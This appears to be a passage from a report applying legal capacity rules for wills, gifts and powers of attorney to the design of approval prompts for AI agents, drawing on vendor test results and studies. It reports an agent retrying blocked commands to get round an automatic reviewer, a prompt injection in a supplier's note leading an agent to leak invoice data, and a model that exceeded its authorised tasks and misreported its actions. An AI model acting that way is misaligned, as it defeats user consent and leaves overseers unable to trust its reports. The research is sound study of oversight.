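| Financial transactions | 100.0% | 100% |
| High-stakes communications | 99.9% | 98% |
| Changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% | Not reported |
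| Confirmations in general | 91.0% | 94% |

The two columns may not be comparable, because the GPT-5.5 report gives scores without describing the test cases. OpenAI also warned that the 91.0% was too low, since many apparent failures were errors in the test.

The measure for ChatGPT agent was recall, the share of necessary approval requests that the agent made. An agent could score 100% by asking before every click, so recall doesn't measure how many needless requests a user would have to answer.

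The tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 measured harm instead. OpenAI gave the model tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. The table shows how often something went wrong, with and without the confirmation policy. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
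|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any bad outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy helped the older model much more, probably because Astra already made fewer mistakes without it. Earlier agents had apparently asked before every financial transaction in simpler tests. But in these deliberately difficult tests, Astra made unauthorised transactions 4.3% of the time even with the policy, possibly because an agent will not ask if it wrongly believes the user has already agreed.

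An approval system also depends on the agent accepting a refusal. In another test, where Auto-review had just rejected an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while Astra never tried to get round it.

### Whether people read what they approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but the percentage alone is weak evidence, because most requests may be safe and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves an even larger share. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, which may make it easier to judge than a single command, though people may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

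Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
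|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each additional approval requirement may therefore make the others less effective.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers used a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Still, the practice environment is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says auto mode lets people get more work done. Its figures for the experiment do not show how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked.

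Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The experiment also cannot show why the testers approved a dangerous command. Some may not have read it, and others may have read it without understanding what it would do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires users to explain an action or answer a question about it before approving it.

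### Google's signed mandates

When an agent buys something, the shop and the card company also need to know whether the customer agreed. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard that different companies' agents can use to prove this. It records consent in mandates, which are digital documents signed cryptographically so that any later change can be detected.

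The version Google announced sorts purchases mainly by whether the customer is present. A customer who is present sees the final basket and signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A customer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, which might allow an agent to buy two concert tickets when they go on sale, up to a certain price. A third document, the payment mandate, shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

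An intent mandate is a standing permission with limits. It can name the permitted sellers or products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry date. It also contains the agent's description of what the customer seems to want, which the customer confirms. Confirming the description lets the customer correct the agent's misunderstandings, but it does not test whether the customer has understood the terms. The signature is good evidence that the customer approved a particular basket, but weaker evidence that they read it.

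### The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use, such as recruitment or border control, so Article 14 would not normally cover an agent that buys groceries. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, but a person does not have to approve every action. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

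The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can remove this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception because the police are among the most likely users. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face.

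The two-person rule is not yet in force. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to biometric identification.

The training requirement is closer to a test of understanding than anything in the product rules, but it concerns the checker's general competence. Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether the two people understood a particular match. The second check also helps less if both people rely on the same misleading image, or if the second person already knows that the first agreed.

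Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. This voluntary guidance recommends that organisations decide in advance which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Unusual behaviour by the agent can also be a reason to involve a person.

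The framework also recommends short approval requests that give the context, because few people can make sense of a long technical log. It warns about automation bias and advises organisations to train approvers and check regularly whether their oversight works. One way to check is to insert a bad request occasionally, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. This would show whether approvers notice obvious dangers, but not whether they understand less obvious ones.

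### Proposals for grading approvals

Several research groups have suggested ways to reduce approval requests without giving agents complete freedom. In Magentic-UI, a system Microsoft researchers described in 2025, a developer first marks each kind of action as always, never or possibly needing approval. A language model then classifies each action in the last group, partly by whether it would be hard to undo. Clicking a button might be harmless on one page and submit a job application on another, so a fixed rule for clicks would require approval too often or too rarely.

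In *GoEX*, Shishir Patil and colleagues (2024) proposed that for some actions, the agent acts first and a person then checks the result and can undo it. This could be easier than judging a command in advance, since most people can recognise a badly organised folder even if they could not have predicted it from the code. If an action cannot be undone, the system limits the possible damage beforehand, for example by restricting what the agent can access.

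The approach works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. An agent can restore a file from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure once a client has read a confidential email. A purchase falls in between, because the user may be able to return it, but only within the shop's time limit.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) grades the relationship between user and agent instead of individual actions. Its five levels describe the user as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver is involved only when the agent meets a risky or previously specified situation, while an observer can watch and stop the agent but does not approve its actions. The levels help a company describe how independent its agent is, but they do not by themselves settle whether sending £200 to a new recipient is risky enough to need approval.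 The company would still have to write a list of actions like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

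## What the legal thresholds suggest for approving AI actions

No author appears to have used the capacity thresholds for wills, contracts, gifts and marriage to decide which of an AI agent's actions need a person's approval. The proposals below are this report's own inferences from the cases, so they have no legal authority.

A few works address closely related questions. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), about consent in dealings between people and robots, notes that consent is legally valid only if the person has the capacity to give it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) analyses AI agents through agency law, the rules about people who act for others. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for outsiders to verify what a user has authorised an agent to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists mental capacity among the familiar legal requirements for dealings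 by AI agents, and would address it partly with a registry record of the person behind each agent. These works mainly concern who is behind an agent and how far its authority goes. The capacity cases also deal with what a person must be able to understand for their approval to be valid.

### Rules drawn from the cases

A judge who sets a capacity threshold names the facts a person must be able to understand, as Martin Nourse did for the gift of a house in *Re Beaney*. Companies that make AI agents mostly name only the actions that need a user's approval. For each class of action, they could also write a short list of the facts a user needs to understand before approving it, and include those facts in the approval request.

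| Class of action | Closest legal act | What the approver should grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Routine purchase | Everyday contract | The item and the price |
| Purchase with a continuing commitment | Larger contract | The total cost, when the commitment ends and how to cancel |
| Large payment with nothing in return | Gift of most of one's property | The money will not come back, how much is left, and who else loses by it |
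| Permanent deletion, or disclosure of private information | None of the four | What will disappear or who will see it, and that nobody can reverse it |
| Standing permission | Power of attorney | What the agent may do without asking again, for how long, and how to stop it |

The analogy is looser for the deletion and disclosure list than for the others, because wills, contracts, gifts and marriages have little in common with publishing a medical letter. But users seem to care about the same points. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they want to know whether an action matches what they asked for, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

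An agent should judge the stakes of an action relative to what the user has. A £900 payment is 1.5% of £60,000 but 90% of £1,000, so a fixed limit in pounds will be too strict for some people and useless for others. The court in *Re Beaney* compared a gift with the giver's other assets, and an agent could compare a payment with the user's assets in the same way. But the user would have to share a lot of private information just to help the agent decide when to ask for approval, and the agent might still see only one of several accounts. It would be simpler to ask the user once to name a sum whose loss would change their plans.

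Repeated small actions should count together, as they do under the series-of-gifts rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of this problem. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the final request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

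Eighty volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests. Each used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
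| The same facts, with one statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Stating the combined effect made no difference when violations depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest screens.

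An approval rule should also classify an action by its effect, as the Californian judges classified trust documents in *Andersen* and *Lintz*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a script called setup.py. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Such uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 reports in that study. A better request would show the user that the script can delete any file in the folder. Sometimes nobody knows what a program will do until it runs, and the request should then list the effect as unknown. The system Hossain and colleagues built keeps "unknown" separate from "allowed", and in its strictest setting it blocks unknown effects as well as violations.

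Some approvals have to stay quick because people make so many of them. Designers can keep these approvals easy and reduce the harm a mistake does. The Law Commission's proposal that marriage should no longer revoke a will takes this approach, since it would reduce the harm a marriage can do without raising the capacity threshold for marrying. Similarly, an email program can hold a message for ten minutes before sending it, and an agent can move files to a folder where the user can recover them for a month. These measures won't help with an urgent message, or with a payment that the recipient spends at once.

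### Standing permission and powers of attorney

A user who chooses "Always allow" is doing something close to granting a power of attorney. In 1988 Mr Justice Hoffmann decided two English cases together, *Re K* and *Re F*, about how much a person must understand to grant an enduring power of attorney. This kind of power remained in force after the person who granted it, the donor, lost mental capacity.

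Miss K understood the enduring power of attorney she signed, but mental disorder left her unable to manage her own property. A Court of Protection official refused to register the power for that reason, and Hoffmann allowed her appeal. In *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F*, he saw no logical reason why she could not give someone else powers she was unable to exercise herself. The grant was valid if she understood its nature and effect.

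This is helpful for AI agents because people often use them for work they can't do themselves. A shopkeeper who can't read code can still meaningfully permit an agent to repair her website. She has to understand what the permission covers, such as whether the agent may take the site offline or see her customers' addresses, but she doesn't have to understand each command.

Hoffmann accepted a list of four matters that a donor should understand. He did not think it enough for the donor to realise that "Cousin William" would be looking after the property. A doctor in Northern Ireland was still using the list to assess a donor in October 2024 (judgment published by Judiciary NI, 2026). Each of the four matters has a rough counterpart for software.

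| What the donor should understand | What an AI user should understand |
|---|---|
| The attorney can take complete authority over the donor's affairs | Which accounts, files and services the agent can use |
| The attorney can generally do anything with the property that the donor could | The agent can do anything the permission covers, including things the user would not have chosen |
| The authority continues if the donor loses capacity | The permission continues while the user is asleep or busy |
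| After that, the donor cannot revoke the power without a court | How to withdraw the permission, and what withdrawal will not undo |

The first two apply only if the power is general. A narrow permission therefore needs less explanation, which is a good reason for software to offer narrow permissions first.

Australian judges have described the same understanding more concretely. Queensland Judgments' *Lambourne v Marrable [2023] QSC 219* (2023) quotes Mr Justice Young's view that a donor must know what sort of things the attorney could do "without further reference to her". It also quotes *Szozda v Szozda* (2010), a New South Wales judgment in which Mr Justice Barrett described a general attorney who need not ask permission beforehand or report afterwards. Such an attorney could pay the donor's bills, but could also sell a treasured stamp collection or have the dog put down. A screen for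 granting standing permission could likewise name one thing the permission allows that the user would hate.

In *Lambourne*, three relatives of Harvey Marrable, who had built up a large bakery business on the Gold Coast, argued that a donor with more complicated affairs must understand more. The judge rejected this for Queensland, partly because its law presumes capacity and requires attorneys to let the donor take part in decisions. Hoffmann had also thought that the legal protections around enduring powers made a very high standard unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a user needs to understand less to give an agent a permission with a spending cap, an expiry date and a reliable record than to give it an unlimited one.

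Many existing permissions are wider than they look. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. A user may understand such a rule only as permission to use Python, which is like knowing only that Cousin William will help with the property. Claude Code's auto mode now sets these very broad rules aside and checks the commands anyway.

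American law has a lighter test for appointing someone to make medical decisions than for making them oneself. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a model law for the states, a person making a health-care decision must understand its nature and consequences, including the main risks and benefits. To appoint a health-care agent, the person need only recognise who the agent is and understand the general nature of their relationship. Someone may therefore be unable to compare treatments but still able to appoint a daughter to choose between them. The Utah Legislature has enacted the same test, which took effect in January 2026.

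The lighter American test depends on an existing relationship. A patient may have known her daughter for fifty years, and that knowledge makes up for much that she can't understand about the treatments. A new user has no such history with an AI agent, and the company can replace the underlying model overnight. Hoffmann's list is therefore a better guide for standing permissions than the American test, which would let users hand over authority with almost no explanation. The American test also suggests that a broad permission should lapse, or at least need confirming, when a substantially different model takes over.

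### A user with £60,000 in savings

Suppose a woman has £60,000 in savings and owns little else. Her AI agent proposes a £40 reorder of cat food, then a £900 exercise bike that commits her to a year's subscription at £30 a month. Later it proposes a £45,000 gift to her nephew, made either all at once or in thirty transfers of £1,500.

| Proposed action | Total cost | Share of savings | Suitable approval |
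|---|---|---|---|
| Cat food | £40 | Less than 0.1% | Standing permission with a monthly cap |
| Bike and subscription | £1,260 | 2.1% | One request showing the full cost and the end date |
| Single gift | £45,000 | 75% | A full explanation, a question about what she will have left, and a day's wait |
| Thirty transfers | £45,000 | 75% | The same as for the single gift, before the first transfer |

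The cat food hardly needs a decision. If she reorders it every month, a cap of £50 per order limits her possible loss to £600 a year, and she will probably notice an unwanted delivery long before she loses that much.

If the agent described the bike as a £900 purchase, it would hide more than a quarter of the cost. She needs to know that she is agreeing to pay £1,260 over the year, and whether the subscription then renews. She does not need to understand the wording of the contract, any more than the sisters in *Gibbons v Wright* had to understand the wording of a mortgage.

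The gift would leave her with £15,000. She should understand that her nephew can keep the money even if she later needs it, and that anyone else she hoped to provide for will get less. If she also owned a house worth £300,000, the gift would be only 12.5% of her wealth and would need less explanation. An agent that could see only her savings would overestimate the stakes, but the error would result in only an unnecessary question and a day's delay.

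A simple limit of £2,000 per transfer wouldn't stop thirty separate transfers that are each below it. Comparing each transfer with her current balance doesn't help much either. A 10% limit wouldn't stop any of them, because the first takes 2.5% of £60,000 and the last takes 9.1% of the remaining £16,500.

The agent could instead keep a running total for each recipient and require full approval before the total exceeds 10% of her original savings. Four transfers come to exactly £6,000, so it would stop before the fifth. If the agent has planned all thirty from the start, it should ask about the £45,000 before it sends anything. The 10% figure is arbitrary. Someone determined to take her money could also use several accounts, so the agent would have to check whether transfers to different accounts share a purpose.

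A running total doesn't show whether money was given away or spent on rent. If she paid a landlord £1,500 a month for thirty months, the total would be the same, but she would have had somewhere to live. She should be able to approve the tenancy once and let the agent make the payments.

### Ability and actual understanding

The comparison is weakest where it relies on capacity itself, because most people who approve an agent's actions can understand them but lack information or aren't paying attention. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment could probably have understood the danger if somebody had explained it, so nearly all of them would have passed a test of ability.

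Rules about actual understanding, such as knowledge and approval for wills or the advice required by *Etridge*, may therefore be a better model. A stricter version is "demonstrably informed consent", under which whoever asks for consent must be able to show that the person giving it understood the important terms.

Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tested the idea on 293 parents, who imagined that their child wanted to use a learning app. The parents read the app's privacy policy in one of six formats, then took a six-question quiz that required five correct answers to pass. In the three formats that let parents consent regardless of their score, 97.3% of those who failed consented. In the other three, parents who failed had to review the material and try again, and 66.4% of them improved their score.

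Only 41.7% of parents passed at the first attempt with the best format, a set of timed slides after the policy, and this format did not clearly outperform plain text. Better presentation alone may therefore achieve little. But the parents were making an imaginary decision about a children's app, and people may read more carefully when £45,000 of their own money is at stake.

For the largest actions, an agent could ask one question that a user can't answer by clicking "yes". The woman with £60,000 might have to type how much she will have left after the gift. If she types £50,000, the agent can explain again. The capacity cases still help to identify which fact to ask about.

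### Judging beforehand

Software has to allow or block an action before it takes place, usually with much less information than a court has afterwards. It may have no sign that a payment is the first of thirty, or that the user has been ill. But it can prompt the user with a question or delay the action until the next day.

Courts see only the few transactions that somebody challenges, whereas software would check all of them. Suppose one large payment in 1,000 is a serious mistake, and a check catches every mistake but also stops 5% of the good payments. For each mistake it caught, the check would interrupt about 50 people who knew what they were doing. That may be acceptable for a £45,000 gift, which few people make more than once, but not for weekly shopping.

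### Who explains the action

The solicitor in *Etridge* had to advise the wife without her husband present, but an AI agent usually writes the explanation of its own proposed action. If it has misunderstood the task or been misled by hidden instructions, the explanation is likely to contain the same error. If an agent described the £45,000 gift as "moving savings", a user who approved it would not have agreed to a gift. In *Dunhill v Burgin*, bad legal advice hid the real decision in much the same way.

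Powers of attorney show how easily the person who benefits from consent can end up arranging it. In the District Court of New Zealand's *Tierney v Dijkstra [2019] NZFC 1434* (2023), a son contacted a lawyer about a document giving him power over the affairs of his father, who was over 90. The father's bank account was then emptied.

English law requires an independent person to certify that the donor of a lasting power of attorney understands it. LexisNexis' *TA v The Public Guardian* (2024) reports a ruling that the certifier must actually form an opinion about the donor's understanding and about any undue influence. Even an honest certifier can be wrong. Elliot's *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified* describes a mother who arranged in 2009 for her son, who had a learning disability, to grant a power. A legal executive interviewed the son in private and certified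 the power, but in 2022 a judge held that the son had lacked the capacity to grant it. By then nobody could find the legal executive, and the court had no details of his assessment.

A second AI model, as in Claude Code's auto mode, can provide some independence, but it checks whether an action is safe, not whether the user has understood it. The approval screen designed by Hossain and colleagues comes closer to independent advice because it takes its facts from a separate record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. That record can still be incomplete. In tests, the monitoring system missed about a tenth of the points at which an agent was about to break the user's rules.

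### Time and autonomy

Better approvals take longer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took about 16 seconds when people were shown a short description and 33 seconds when they were shown the combined effect. For 100 approvals a day, that would be 55 minutes instead of 27. People would soon stop reading the requests or turn them off. Companies are also moving towards fewer requests. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automatic checks would replace most approvals by default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

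Strict approvals also limit what people may do with their own money. The law lets capable adults make unwise decisions, and a company has less right than a judge to overrule them. If the woman still wants to make the gift after a clear explanation, the agent should not refuse just because it thinks her nephew will waste the money. Lord Nicholls took much the same view of solicitors in *Etridge*.

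A strict rule does less harm in software than in court, since a user who fails an agent's check can usually make the payment through her bank. But a user who is blind or has difficulty typing may depend on the agent for banking, and the check would then be a barrier that other customers don't face. It should therefore accept spoken answers, offer simpler explanations and let a trusted person help, much as section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act accepts any means of communication.

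### When the agent exceeds its authority

All these rules assume that the agent stops when it should. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

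An approval tier would have done little to protect such a model's users. The woman might set a £50 limit, and the agent could spend £900 and report that it had spent £40. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope, which suggests that training an agent to overcome obstacles can also make it more likely to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

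Human attorneys exceed their authority too, and agency law has rules about who then bears the loss. Those rules may get the woman her £900 back, but they can't restore a deleted archive or undo the disclosure of a medical letter to a stranger. The most important limits should therefore operate outside the agent. Her bank could refuse any payment above £50 unless she confirms it on her own phone, whatever the agent reports. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar barrier between an agent and its tools. For one agent, it reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden effect actually occurred from 43.3% to 5.0%.
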